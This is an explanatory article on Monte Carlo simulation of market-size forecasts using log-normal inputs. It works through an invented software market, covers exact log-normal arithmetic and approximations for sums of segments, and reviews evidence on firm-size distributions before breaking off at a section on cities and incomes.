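# Monte Carlo simulation of economic forecasts with log-normal inputs

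## From a single forecast to a range of simulated outcomes

A market-size forecast estimates how much customers will spend on a product in a given year. Forecasters usually calculate it from smaller quantities: how many customers could buy, what share of them will, and how much each buyer will spend. These inputs are guesses of varying quality, and Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain they make the total. A computer picks a random value for each input from a range the forecaster considers plausible, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The result is a range of possible totals, with more of them clustered around the likelier values. Physicists developed the method in the 1940s for nuclear weapons research, and business analysts adopted it in the 1960s. Analysts often describe the plausible range of an economic input with a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve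 suited to positive quantities that may turn out several times larger or smaller than expected.

### The worked market

Consider an invented market for a new kind of business software. Its yearly revenue, meaning the sales of all sellers together, depends on three numbers:

yearly revenue = potential customers × share who buy × yearly spend per buyer

The forecaster is unsure of all three, and writes down three values for each.

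| Input | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential customers | 2 million | 4 million | 8 million |
| Share who buy | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly spend per buyer | $250 | $1,000 | $4,000 |

A percentile is a value that the true value has a given chance of falling below. The forecaster's 5th percentile is 2 million potential customers and the 95th is 8 million, so the forecaster sees a 5% chance that there are fewer than 2 million and a 5% chance that there are more than 8 million. The range between these percentiles is the 90% interval. The median is the 50th percentile, so the true value is equally likely to be above or below it.

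Multiplying the three medians gives $400 million, and many forecasters would stop there. But the result would be the same if every input were known to within 5%, and a company considering entering the market should act very differently in that case. Suppose entry is profitable only if the market is worth at least $200 million a year. The $400 million forecast is twice that threshold, but it doesn't show how likely the market is to fall below it.

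The usual remedy is a low case and a high case. With all three inputs at their low ends, revenue is 2 million × 5% × $250, or $25 million. With all three at their high ends, it is $6.4 billion. Engelhard and Anderson (1983), in *A Method of Assessing Risk in Forestry Investments*, object that a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate give a range without showing which values in it are likely. The range here is also much wider than a 90% interval. If the inputs are independent, meaning that knowing one tells you nothing about the others, the chance that all three fall below their 5th percentiles is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. Revenue can fall below $25 million in other ways, such as through very low spending alone, but the total chance is still only about 1 in 280, compared with 1 in 20 for a true 5th percentile. The chance that revenue falls between $25 million and $6.4 billion is more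 than 99%. INFORMS's *Executive briefing on simulation in strategic forecasting* (2011), an article for managers from the American society for operations research, identifies multiplying percentiles as a mistake that forecasters should teach their readers to avoid.

### The simulation in five steps

The forecaster first writes a formula for the total. A good formula breaks the total into quantities that people can investigate separately, and it can also account for connections between them. *Sales Forecasting Example*, from the spreadsheet template publisher Vertex42, calculates a company's income as the number of sales leads × the rate at which leads become sales × the profit per sale. The company also pays for its leads, so the number of leads appears in both the income and expense parts of the formula, and a higher random value for it raises both.

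Second, each input needs a probability distribution, a rule that assigns a probability to every range of values the input might take. The most familiar is the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. It is defined by its mean, or average, and its standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the mean (it is the square root of the average squared distance). A normal distribution fits spend per buyer badly because a symmetric curve centred on $1,000 with its 95th percentile at $4,000 would have its 5th percentile at minus $2,000.

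The forecaster's intervals are symmetric in terms of ratios. The median of 4 million is twice 2 million and half of 8 million, and the median of $1,000 is four times $250 and a quarter of $4,000. Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal distances. The natural logarithm of a number is the power to which the constant e, about 2.718, must be raised to produce that number, and any doubling adds about 0.69 to it, whether from 2 to 4 or from 4 to 8. Each median is therefore exactly halfway between the ends of its interval on a logarithmic scale, so a bell curve fits. A quantity whose logarithm follows a normal distribution has a log-normal distribution, and all three inputs of the worked market get one.

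The third step is to draw. The computer generates a random number between 0 and 1 for each input and treats it as a percentile. If the number for potential customers is 0.31, the simulation takes the 31st percentile of that distribution, which is about 3.25 million. Values near the median come up often and extreme ones seldom, in the proportions that the forecaster laid down. The fourth step is ordinary arithmetic, since the computer puts the three values into the formula. One set of input values, together with the revenue calculated from it, makes one draw. Here are three:

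| Draw | Potential customers | Share who buy | Yearly spend per buyer | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 million | 13.8% | $371 | $166 million |
| 2 | 6.19 million | 9.18% | $808 | $459 million |
| 3 | 4.22 million | 6.91% | $3,469 | $1,012 million |

In the first draw, a fairly large share of customers buys, but each spends little. In the third, few customers buy, but revenue still exceeds $1 billion because spending per customer is near the top of its range. Mixed draws like these are far more common than draws in which the inputs are all unfavorable or all favorable, which is why the low and high cases lie so far into the tails of the simulated distribution.

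Fifth, the forecaster repeats the drawing and calculating, sorts the results from smallest to largest, and summarises them. Ten thousand draws are enough to estimate the median to within a percent or two. With enough draws, the median for the worked market converges to $400 million and the 90% interval to roughly $73 million to $2.2 billion. The top of that interval is about 30 times the bottom, compared with 256 times for the range built from low and high cases.

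About a quarter of the draws fall below the $200 million market the company needs. The mean of the draws is about $680 million, well above the median, because a minority of very large results pulls it up; only three draws in ten exceed it. The standard deviation is about $940 million. Percentiles describe this result better than the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, which would be a sensible summary of a bell curve but here gives a range that starts below zero.

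### From solitaire to investment risk

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam traced the idea to games of solitaire he played while recovering from an illness in 1946, in remarks reproduced in *Stan Ulam, John von Neumann, and the Monte Carlo Method* (Eckhardt, 1987). He tried to calculate the chance that a game would come out. The combinatorics were too difficult for him, and he wondered whether it might be more practical to lay out a hundred games and count the successes. Ulam saw that the new electronic computers could treat the diffusion of neutrons in a similar way, and told John von Neumann, who in March 1947 sent a detailed plan to Robert Richtmyer, head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Their colleague Nicholas Metropolis suggested the name, which he explains in *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method* (1987) as a reference to an uncle of Ulam's who borrowed money from relatives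 because he "just had to go to Monte Carlo". Metropolis also credits Enrico Fermi with using the technique in Rome some fifteen years earlier, on a mechanical adding machine, without publishing it. Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*, date the first computerised Monte Carlo simulation to April 1948, when a team that included Metropolis and both John and Klara von Neumann ran it on ENIAC, an early electronic computer.

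David Hertz, who had joined the consultancy McKinsey in 1963, brought the method to business with a 1964 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, arguing that companies should use probability distributions in their investment decisions. In its biography of Hertz, INFORMS counts more than a thousand citations of the article. *Le modèle de Hertz* (Hurter, 1988), a Swiss doctoral thesis, describes the scheme and its nine inputs in detail. Four describe the market (its size, its growth rate, the company's share and the selling price), two describe fixed and variable operating costs, and three describe the investment itself (the sum invested, its useful life and its residual value). Hertz's program drew a value for each input and calculated the rate of return, repeating the process 3,600 times. Managers received a curve showing the chance of reaching any given return, along with the probability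 and size of a loss. Hertz stressed that these results could differ from those of a conventional analysis of the same basic data, purely because the method included the managers' uncertainty.

Hertz based his case against single estimates on a short calculation, which Hurter quotes. If a forecast depends on five educated guesses, each with a 60% chance of being correct, the chance that all five are correct is 0.6⁵, or 8%. This figure is slightly beside the point because it assumes independent guesses and measures only how often every guess is right. Errors can cancel, so a market with fewer customers but higher spending than expected may still total $400 million. The stronger argument is that a manager wants to know the chance of doing at least that well, which a single estimate doesn't give.

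Engelhard and Anderson applied Hertz's method to a plantation of slash pine, planted and then harvested after 30 years. The first draw combined, among other things, $73 an acre for site preparation, 2,460 cubic feet of timber and a price of 32 cents a cubic foot, for a return of a little over 6% a year. After 10,000 draws, they could compare the distribution of returns with the conventional estimate of about 5.1%, calculated from the most likely value of each input. The investment returned at least 5.1% in 42.7% of draws. Half the draws returned 4.9% or more, so the conventional figure was only a little optimistic as a central estimate. But it did not show the risk of a loss, which occurred in 503 draws, all of them due to the 5% chance they had allowed for a catastrophe or a change of land use.

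These percentages are only as reliable as the distributions used to calculate them, and Engelhard and Anderson admit that theirs were subjective and, because they were based on regional data, exaggerated the risk to an individual firm. Van Groenendaal and Kleijnen (1997) are much more critical in *On the assessment of economic risk*. They argue that for large projects, Hertz's method needs so much information about the inputs that its results are unreliable. They also deny that the probability of a loss measures economic risk, because a project's risk depends on how its returns move with those of other projects and with national income. This second objection matters much less for estimating the size of a market than for choosing investments. The first applies to any simulation, but less to a formula with three inputs than to a model of a gas pipeline network.

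A speaker at a pharmaceutical conference concluded that forecasters should simulate only when they are really sure of their assumptions. The INFORMS article calls this misinformation and recommends simulation most strongly where assumptions are least certain and the stakes are highest. The article is surely right about this. A single number looks the same however little evidence supports it, but a forecaster who knows little can show that uncertainty by choosing a wide distribution. The risk is that such a forecaster will choose a narrow one instead.

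### One unknown total, many different customers

An input distribution has to describe the forecaster's uncertainty about the input, not variation among individual buyers. In the worked market, the interval from $250 to $4,000 expresses uncertainty about a single number, the average spend across all buyers in the year. Individual buyers will also differ from one another, with a two-person firm paying perhaps $60 and a bank $90,000, and this variation would remain even if the forecaster knew the average to the dollar.

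People often confuse variation in spending between customers with uncertainty about the average, because survey data also come as a distribution and look ready to use. Suppose a survey finds average spending of $1,000, with a standard deviation of $3,000 between customers. Using this spread as the input distribution makes the forecast much too uncertain, because each draw then applies one randomly chosen customer's spending to every buyer in the market. The opposite error is to simulate 400,000 buyers one by one from the survey and add up their spending. High and low spenders then cancel almost perfectly, and the standard deviation of the average is $3,000 divided by the square root of 400,000, which is less than $5. The simulation therefore treats spending per buyer as practically certain, even though the survey may have reached the wrong firms or prices may halve before the forecast year.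 Errors of that kind shift spending for all buyers together, so they do not cancel.

The forestry paper has a small example of the same problem. Machines were to plant three-quarters of the seedlings, at $11 to $18.50 an acre, and workers would plant the rest by hand, at $22 to $25. Engelhard and Anderson entered these shares as probabilities, and their first draw gave a planting cost of $12.88, which only machine planting can produce. That is reasonable for one plantation picked at random, but a company with several hundred plantations knows the mix, so its average cost must lie between about $14 and $20 an acre.

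## The log-normal distribution and the arithmetic of multiplied uncertainties

The three inputs for the market in the worked example are log-normal and the formula only multiplies them, so a forecaster with a pocket calculator can find the median, the mean and any percentile exactly, without a simulation. The forecaster can also use these exact values to check a simulation. This method stops working when the formula adds uncertain amounts, as it must when a market has several segments.

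### The curve and its formulas

Two parameters define a log-normal distribution. The first, μ, is the mean of the quantity's natural logarithm. The second, σ, is the log standard deviation, meaning the standard deviation of that logarithm. If Y is the logarithm and X = e^Y the quantity itself, the height of the curve for X at a value x is

f(x) = 1 / (xσ√(2π)) × e^(−(ln x − μ)² / (2σ²))

This is a bell curve in ln x, apart from the x in the first denominator. The x appears because a step of fixed size on the logarithmic scale covers a longer stretch of the ordinary scale as x grows, so the same probability is spread more thinly.

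Exponentiating preserves order, so each percentile of X is the exponential of the same percentile of Y. The median of Y is μ, so the median of X is e^μ. The 5th and 95th percentiles of a normal distribution lie 1.645 standard deviations below and above its mean, so those of X are e^(μ − 1.645σ) and e^(μ + 1.645σ). Dividing or multiplying the median by e^(1.645σ) therefore gives the 5th or 95th percentile. This number is the error factor, which is 4 for yearly spend per buyer.

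The mean does not carry over, because exponentiation stretches the upper half of the bell curve more than the lower half. To find it, average e^y over the normal distribution of y. The exponent inside the integral is y − (y − μ)²/(2σ²), and completing the square turns it into

μ + σ²/2 − (y − μ − σ²)²/(2σ²)

The last term describes another bell curve of the same width, centred on μ + σ² instead of μ. The area under it is 1, so the mean of X is e^(μ + σ²/2).

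The mode, or most likely value, is where the density f(x) peaks. The logarithm of f(x) is a constant minus ln x minus (ln x − μ)²/(2σ²). Its slope with respect to ln x is zero where ln x = μ − σ², so the mode is e^(μ − σ²).

As σ grows, the mode and the mean move away from the median in opposite directions, and they do so quickly.

| σ | Error factor | Mode ÷ median | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
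| 0.10 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 1.005 |
| 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 1.09 |
| 0.84 | 4 | 0.49 | 1.43 |
| 1.03 | 5.5 | 0.34 | 1.70 |
| 2.00 | 27 | 0.02 | 7.39 |

At σ = 0.1 the mean, median and mode nearly coincide, and the curve is hard to tell from a normal one. At σ = 2 the mean is about 7.4 times the median, and the median is about 55 times the mode, so the word "average" is ambiguous.

### From an interval to the parameters

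Forecasters seldom think in terms of μ and σ, but they can state a 90% interval, and its two ends fix both parameters. On the logarithmic scale the median lies midway between the ends, so it equals their geometric mean, √(low × high). The ends are 2 × 1.645 = 3.29 standard deviations apart, so

σ = ln(high ÷ low) / 3.29

For potential customers, the interval from 2 million to 8 million gives a median of √(2 × 8) = 4 million and σ = ln 4 / 3.29 = 0.42. The interval for the share who buy has the same ratio between its ends, so σ is the same. For spend per buyer, the median is √(250 × 4,000) = $1,000 and σ = ln 16 / 3.29 = 0.84. The divisor changes from 3.29 to 2.56 for an 80% interval and to 3.92 for a 95% interval.

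The ordinary midpoint of the interval is higher than the median. For spend per buyer, the midpoint is $2,125, and the true value has only a 19% chance of exceeding it. The forecaster's own median is a useful check, since two percentiles are enough to determine a log-normal. If the forecaster had put the median number of customers at 5 million, no log-normal would have matched all three percentiles.

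Published figures often give a mean m and a standard deviation s rather than the log-normal parameters μ and σ. Rook and Kerman (2015), in *Approximating the Sum of Correlated Lognormals*, give the conversion as σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln m − σ²/2. A mean spend of $1,426 with a standard deviation of $1,451 gives σ = 0.84 and a median of $1,000. Some programs take m and s and others take μ and σ, so it's worth checking which pair a program uses.

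### Why products stay log-normal

If X₁ and X₂ are independent log-normal quantities with parameters μ₁, σ₁ and μ₂, σ₂, the logarithm of their product is ln X₁ + ln X₂. This is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is also normal, and its mean and variance (the square of its standard deviation) are the sums of their means and variances. The product is therefore log-normal, with parameters μ₁ + μ₂ and √(σ₁² + σ₂²).

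The quotient X₁/X₂ has a log mean of μ₁ − μ₂ because the logarithms subtract. The log variances still add, because an uncertain divisor makes the result less certain. Raising X₁ to a power k multiplies its logarithm by k, so μ₁ becomes kμ₁ and σ₁ becomes |k|σ₁. Squaring an input therefore doubles its σ, while the product of two independent inputs with the same σ has a σ only √2, or about 1.41, times as large.

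Braband and Schäbe (2015), in *Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Safety Integrity Level Composition*, applied the rule to railway safety. They multiplied a hazard rate with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.15 by a risk-reduction factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 (leaving out powers of ten). The log standard deviations of 0.268 and 0.294 combine to 0.397. They also simulated the product with normal inputs and got a curve close to the log-normal one, though not identical, so the choice between the two distributions hardly matters for inputs this narrow.

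They also ask how precise inputs must be for a result of a given precision. If the result may span a factor of 10, they find that inputs spanning a factor of √10, or about 3.2, allow two or three multiplications. This is consistent with the square-root rule. Combining four equally uncertain inputs takes three multiplications and doubles σ, and doubling the width on the logarithmic scale turns a factor of √10 into a factor of 10. Two of the worked market's inputs span a factor of 4 and the third a factor of 16, so its result had to span much more than a factor of 10.

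### The worked market, solved exactly

| | Median | σ | σ² | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential customers | 4 million | 0.421 | 0.1776 | 3.35 million | 4.37 million |
| Share who buy | 10% | 0.421 | 0.1776 | 8.37% | 10.93% |
| Yearly spend per buyer | $1,000 | 0.843 | 0.7103 | $491 | $1,426 |
| Yearly revenue | $400 million | 1.032 | 1.0655 | $138 million | $681 million |

The last row follows from the rows above it. The three log variances add up to 1.0655, which gives a log standard deviation of 1.032. The mean is $400 million × e^(1.0655/2), or $681 million. The error factor is e^(1.645 × 1.032) = 5.46, so the 90% interval runs from $73 million to $2.18 billion.

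Counting doublings is a quicker way to get the interval. The inputs have error factors of 2, 2 and 4, or one, one and two doublings. Doublings are steps on a logarithmic scale, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives √(1² + 1² + 2²) = 2.45 doublings, and 2^2.45 is 5.46 again. Adding the doublings without squaring gives four, or a factor of 16, which is the error behind the low and high cases.

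The chance of any particular outcome can be calculated from its distance from the median, measured in standard deviations on the logarithmic scale. For $1 billion this distance is ln(1,000/400) / 1.032 = 0.89, which a normally distributed variable has an 18.7% chance of exceeding. The $200 million the company needs lies 0.67 standard deviations below the median, so revenue has a 25.1% chance of falling short. The simulation of 10,000 draws should reproduce these figures to within its sampling error, and a larger discrepancy means there is a mistake in the code.

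The centre of the shifted bell curve from the derivation of the mean, μ + σ², is the logarithm of the value above which outcomes contribute half of the mean. In the worked market that value is $1.16 billion, which revenue has a 15% chance of exceeding, so half of the $681 million mean depends on the forecaster's view of the top 15% of outcomes. Forecasters usually know least about this part of the distribution. Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou, in *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables*, compute such shares for a range of σ and find that for σ below about 0.25 all values contribute almost equally to the mean.

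### What happens when single values are plugged in

Many forecasts use a single number for each input. As the table shows, multiplying the medians of the inputs gives the median revenue, and multiplying their means gives the mean revenue (4.37 million × 10.93% × $1,426 = $681 million). Multiplying means works for independent inputs with any distribution. Multiplying medians doesn't always work, but it does here because the logarithms of the inputs are symmetrically distributed.

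Multiplying the modes of the inputs gives the mode of revenue, $138 million. A forecaster who asks three experts for the "most likely" value of each input may well get this figure, but revenue has an 85% chance of exceeding it. With inputs this skewed, using the modes gives a forecast of about a third of the median.

Mixing means and medians is probably the most common case. Average spending often comes from a survey, as a mean, while the number of customers is someone's middle guess, or median. Multiplying the mean spend by the other two medians gives $571 million, which is neither the median nor the mean of the quantity being forecast.

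The rule for means does not hold for division. Suppose customers have set aside a fixed $1 million for licences, and the price is equally likely to be $500 or $2,000. They buy either 2,000 or 500 licences, so the mean is 1,250, but dividing the budget by the mean price of $1,250 gives only 800. The mean of 1/price is always higher than 1/(mean price) when the price is uncertain, and for a log-normal price it is higher by a factor of e^(σ²). With a price as uncertain as the worked market's spend per buyer, that factor is 2.03. A budget of $400 million divided by the mean price of $1,426 gives about 280,000 licences, but the true mean is about 571,000. Dividing the budget by the median price still gives the correct median, 400,000 licences.

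### Adding segments

Suppose the company also sells in a second country, whose market has the same distribution as the first. We assume the two markets are independent, although in reality a recession or a cheaper rival would probably affect both. Total revenue is now the sum of two log-normals, so the simple arithmetic for products no longer applies. *High-Resolution Tensor-Network Fourier Methods for Exponentially Compressed Non-Gaussian Aggregate Distributions* (2026) notes that a sum of log-normals is not log-normal and that its density has no closed form, meaning no formula built from standard functions. Asmussen, Goffard and Laub point out in *Orthonormal polynomial expansions and lognormal sum densities* (2016) that this is true even for two independent terms with the same distribution.

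The mean and variance of the sum are easy, however, since means always add and the variances of independent quantities do too. The classical approximation treats the total as a log-normal with exactly that mean and variance. Engineers know it as the Fenton–Wilkinson method, after a 1960 paper by L. Fenton and earlier work by R. I. Wilkinson at Bell Labs in the 1930s. For the two countries it takes four steps:

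1. The mean is 2 × $681 million = $1,363 million.
2. The standard deviation is √2 × $940 million = $1,329 million.
3. The conversion formula gives σ² = ln(1 + (1,329/1,363)²) = 0.668, so σ is 0.82.
4. The median is $1,363 million ÷ e^(0.668/2) = $976 million, and the error factor is e^(1.645 × 0.82), or about 3.84.

Numerical integration of the true distribution shows how close this comes.

| Total for two countries | Fenton–Wilkinson | True value |
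|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | $254 million | about $280 million |
| Median | $976 million | about $990 million |
| 95th percentile | $3.74 billion | about $3.65 billion |

The approximation is about 10% too low at the low end and within 3% elsewhere, which is good enough for nearly any market forecast. The total's relative uncertainty is also lower than that of either country alone (σ is 0.82 rather than 1.03), because a good result in one country can offset a poor result in the other.

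Romeo and colleagues propose the Fenton–Wilkinson method for σ² up to about 1, so the worked market is at the edge of that range. The method fails if σ is raised to 2 for each country while the medians stay at $400 million. The 90% interval for each country then runs from $15 million to $10.7 billion, as it might for a product that nobody has built yet. The method gives a median total of $1.12 billion, which must be too low because the larger of the two markets, whichever it turns out to be, has a median of $1.19 billion by itself. The true median of the total is about $1.47 billion. At the 5th percentile, the method gives $56 million for the total, compared with $87 million for the larger market alone.

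This happens because the variance depends heavily on rare outcomes. At σ = 2, outcomes with a combined probability of about 1 in 30,000 contribute half of the average squared value, from which the variance is calculated. Matching the variance therefore fits the curve to very rare outcomes and makes it less accurate in the middle. At σ = 1.03, the corresponding outcomes have a probability of about 1 in 50, and matching the variance reduces accuracy much less.

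Researchers have proposed many refinements. Rook and Kerman describe one by Schwartz and Yeh (1982), which matches the mean and variance of the logarithm of the total. *On the Approximation of the Sum of Lognormals* (2015) reports that this method is accurate in the lower tail, whereas Fenton–Wilkinson is acceptable in the upper one. No single log-normal fits both tails, because the two tails of the sum behave differently. Huang (2026), in *Comonotonic and moment matching approximations for sums of lognormal random variables*, starts from a simplified sum driven by a single random number and reweights it until its moments (the averages of its powers) are correct. This improves the upper tail, but a sequel, *Comonotonic and moment matching approximations for sums of lognormal random variables II* (2026), notes that matching a finite number of moments doesn't guarantee better percentiles. Even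 matching all of them may not be enough, because different distributions can share every moment of a log-normal. Asmussen and colleagues show a series of corrections to a log-normal curve that converges to the wrong answer.

Sources differ on how the number of segments affects accuracy. *Exponential Family Techniques for the Lognormal Left Tail* (2014) considers Fenton–Wilkinson inaccurate when there are few terms or σ is high, particularly in the tails. Botev, Salomone and Mackinlay (2017), in *Accurate Computation of the Distribution of Sums of Dependent Log-Normals*, say that moment matching becomes less accurate beyond a very few terms. The two papers probably describe different parts of the curve. The total of many similar, independent segments approaches a normal distribution, and a narrow log-normal is also nearly normal, so the approximation fits well in the middle. Botev and colleagues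 study very small probabilities, where a tiny absolute error can be a huge relative one.

### Why one segment dominates an extreme total

With σ again set to 1.03, the larger country typically supplies a little over 70% of the two-country total when that total is near its median, and about 85% when it is $3.7 billion. A very high total usually comes mostly from one country, because one extremely high result is more likely than two very high ones at once.

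Heavy-tailed distributions have upper tails that thin out more slowly than an exponential's. In *The principle of a single big jump*, Foss, Konstantopoulos and Zachary (2005) state that, for a large class of these distributions, the chance that a sum of independent, identically distributed terms exceeds a very high threshold is almost equal to the chance that its largest term does so alone. The log-normal belongs to this class. When the segments differ, the one with the largest σ governs the far upper tail, whatever its median, as Gulisashvili and Tankov (2013) note in *Tail behavior of sums and differences of log-normal random variables*. The lower tail depends jointly on all the segments that affect it, since a total can be tiny only if every segment is.

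A small, very uncertain segment can therefore dominate the upper tail of a forecast. Suppose the market in the worked example has a sideline with a median of only $40 million but a σ of 2. The market and the sideline each have about a 0.9% chance of exceeding $4.7 billion, and the sideline is more likely to exceed any higher figure. I would be suspicious of such a forecast, because a carelessly chosen σ of 2 for a minor product determines the best case for the whole company.

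### Which forecasts need a simulation

A forecast that only multiplies, divides and raises independent log-normal inputs to powers has an exact solution that takes a few minutes to work out by hand. Dependence between the inputs changes the log variance but needn't prevent an exact solution. The mean of a total across segments can also be found exactly, because the segment means add whatever the shapes of their distributions. For the percentiles of a total, the Fenton–Wilkinson approximation is reasonable as long as σ is no more than about 1 in each segment.

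Simulation is easier and safer when a formula does more than multiply log-normal inputs. Subtracting costs from revenue calls for simulation, because profit can be negative and a log-normal variable cannot. A cap on sales, a rule such as "enter the second country only if the first succeeds", or an input with some other distribution also calls for it. If a formula adds several products, the forecaster can still reduce each independent product to a single log-normal by hand and simulate only the addition.

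Ordinary simulation is enough to estimate the 5th and 95th percentiles of a forecast, but it is impractical for extremely unlikely events, which market forecasts rarely need to consider. Botev and colleagues consider a sum of twenty log-normals whose chance of falling below 1 is about 4 in 10 trillion. Plain random draws would take more than 2 trillion attempts, on average, to produce a single case. Their method samples the rare event more often and corrects for the resulting bias, so a million draws can estimate the probability to within about 1%.

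## Why economic quantities are treated as log-normal, and where the data disagree

The calculations so far assume log-normal inputs. Economists justify this assumption by how firms, cities and incomes grow, and statisticians justify it by how little a forecaster usually knows. Data on firms and cities fit a log-normal distribution over most of the range, but often not for the largest 1%. It is a separate question whether these data are relevant to a forecaster's belief about a single market.

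### Gibrat's law, step by step

In 1931 Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's chance of growing by any given percentage does not depend on its size. Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette (2009), in *Gibrat's law for cities*, set out how the log-normal follows. Let S₀ be a firm's sales today, Sₜ its sales after t years, and aₜ the random factor by which sales change in year t. Then Sₜ = aₜ × Sₜ₋₁, and taking logarithms for every year in turn gives

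ln Sₜ = ln S₀ + ln a₁ + ln a₂ + … + ln aₜ

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent random quantities is approximately normal as long as none of them dominates. If the yearly values of ln a are independent, with mean A and standard deviation B, then ln Sₜ is approximately normal with mean ln S₀ + tA and standard deviation B√t, so sales are approximately log-normal. The argument depends on the shocks being percentages, because shocks of fixed dollar amounts would make sales approximately normal instead.

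If a firm has sales of $1 million and is equally likely to grow or shrink by 20% each year, the logarithm of its annual growth factor is either 0.182 or −0.223, so A is −0.020 and B is 0.203. After 25 years, the firm's median sales are about $600,000 and σ is 1.01, almost as large as the σ of revenue in the worked market. Mean sales are still $1 million because the growth factor averages exactly 1.

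The standard deviation B√t grows without limit, so the formula implies that firm sizes spread further apart every year. But Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2018), in *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*, fitted log-normals to the number of employees at nearly all private US employers outside farming, and found a σ of 1.81 in 1982 and 1.80 in 2012. If the same firms had all survived those thirty years, with shocks as large as in the example, σ would have reached 2.12. Gibrat's law by itself doesn't account for firms opening and closing.

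A small change to the law stops the spreading. If each firm also receives a small positive amount every year, it can't keep shrinking towards zero. Malevergne and colleagues explain that the sizes then settle into a stable distribution, provided ln a is negative on average, and that its upper tail is a Pareto distribution, or power law. In that tail, the chance of exceeding a size s is proportional to s^(−α), where a lower tail exponent α means a heavier tail. The tail follows a power law however small the yearly addition is. The exponent is the value of α at which a^α averages 1. In the example, a itself averages 1, so α = 1. This case is Zipf's law, under which doubling a size halves the number of firms that exceed it. Proportional growth can thus produce either a log-normal distribution or a power-law tail, depending on what happens to the smallest firms.

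### The maximum-entropy argument

The entropy of a density p(y), −∫ p(y) ln p(y) dy, measures how widely and evenly the density spreads its probability. According to the maximum-entropy argument, a forecaster should choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the known facts, because any other choice assumes information the forecaster doesn't have.

Suppose the forecaster knows only the mean and variance of Y = ln X. Maximising the entropy under these two constraints, with Lagrange multipliers, gives

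ln p(y) = a + by + cy²

where the constants a, b and c make the total probability, the mean and the variance come out right. This is a bell curve in y, so X is log-normal.

If the forecaster instead knows the mean of ln X and a minimum value for X, the same procedure gives a Pareto distribution. If the forecaster knows only that X is positive and the mean of X itself, it gives an exponential distribution. A forecaster therefore can't use this argument to choose between the log-normal and the Pareto without first deciding which facts are known.

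The maximum entropy argument also fits the market in the worked example less well than it seems to. The forecaster stated percentiles, and the formula that turned each interval into a σ already assumed a log-normal. It is therefore circular to use that σ to supply the "known" variance and then derive a log-normal from it. Maximum entropy makes the log-normal a reasonable default for someone who knows the typical size of past errors on a logarithmic scale, but few market forecasters do.

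### Firm sizes

Economists since Gibrat have usually described firm sizes as log-normal, often on the evidence of listed companies. *Zipf distribution of US firm sizes* (Axtell, 2001) used data on all tax-paying US firms and found a power law with an exponent of 1.059, close to Zipf's law. An earlier draft, *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed* (2001), reports that in 1997 Compustat, a database of listed companies, contained 149 firms with five to nine employees, whereas the Census Bureau counted about a million. A sample with so few small firms can look log-normal even if the whole population does not. Sample selection is probably not the full explanation, because *Re-examination of the size distribution of firms* (Kaizoji, Iyetomi and Ikeda) took American and Japanese companies from the same Bloomberg database and found approximately log-normal sizes in the United States but a Pareto upper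 tail in Japan.

Axtell's method gives the few largest firms too much influence. It groups firms into 13 size classes, each about three times as wide as the one before, and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the counts. Every class has the same weight, so the six firms with more than 265,720 employees affect the line as much as the 1.6 million firms with two to four. Kondo and colleagues repeated the procedure on their own data and got an exponent of 1.057, so the two datasets agree. They then used maximum likelihood, which finds the parameters that make the observed sizes most probable and gives every firm equal weight. For the 4.77 million firms of 1997, the best power law had an exponent of 0.61, which would make the mean firm size infinite. The best log-normal, with μ = 1.17 and σ = 1.74, fitted much better.

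They also simulated firms from each fitted curve and compared them with public Census tables.

| | Census, 1997 | Log-normal | Power law, α = 1.06 | Log-normal × Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with 1–4 employees, share of all firms | 54.8% | 54.9% | 81.9% | 55.8% |
| Firms with 1–4 employees, share of all jobs | 5.7% | 7.0% | 11.6% | 6.6% |
| Firms with 10,000 or more employees, share of all jobs | 24.7% | 0.2% | 36.6% | 15.6% |

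The log-normal predicts the number of very small firms almost exactly but predicts almost none of the largest ones. About 800 firms, fewer than one in 5,000, had 10,000 or more employees. Because these firms employed a quarter of all workers, a log-normal can fit the sizes of nearly all firms and still leave out a large share of employment.

Kondo and colleagues nevertheless describe the log-normal as the better fit "even far in the upper tail". They refitted both curves to firms above a series of size thresholds and compared how probable each curve made the data. The Pareto fit better at thresholds from 25 to 200 employees, neither fit better at 300, and the log-normal fit better at 10 and below and from 400 to 10,000. This is weaker evidence for the log-normal than it seems, because its parameters change with the threshold. Its σ is 1.74 for all firms but 5.4 for those with at least 500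 employees. On logarithmic scales, a power law's density is a straight line, whereas a log-normal's steepens by 2.3/σ² with every tenfold increase in size. That is 0.76 at σ = 1.74 but only 0.08 at σ = 5.4, so the log-normal fitted to the larger firms is itself close to a power law.

The last column of the table multiplies a log-normal variable by a Pareto one. The published version of the study, *Heavy tailed but not Zipf* (2023), favors this combination over a log-normal alone. *Sorting along Business Cycles* (2026), a model of firms over booms and recessions, uses the same product and explains that it keeps the Pareto tail because the log-normal factor's tail thins out faster. A market forecast that multiplies several log-normal inputs by a single Pareto one would also have a Pareto tail.

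Studies of other countries mostly agree that no simple distribution fits firm sizes exactly. Bee, Riccaboni and Schiavo (2017), in *Where Gibrat meets Zipf*, applied a maximum-entropy test to all French firms and rejected the Pareto for the whole distribution. *Zipf's law in the distribution of Brazilian firm size* (2024), which covers 1996 to 2020, rejects an exact Pareto, Zipf or log-normal distribution in most cases, although the Pareto and log-normal both approximate the data well. For American metropolitan areas, *Employment-access constraints in the 15-minute city* (2026) reports that the fitted power law becomes steeper as the fit excludes more of the smaller firms, as expected when the distribution is curved on a log-log plot. With this many observations, a test will reject almost any formula, so the size of the error and where it falls in the distribution matter more to a forecaster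 than the rejection itself.

### City sizes and incomes

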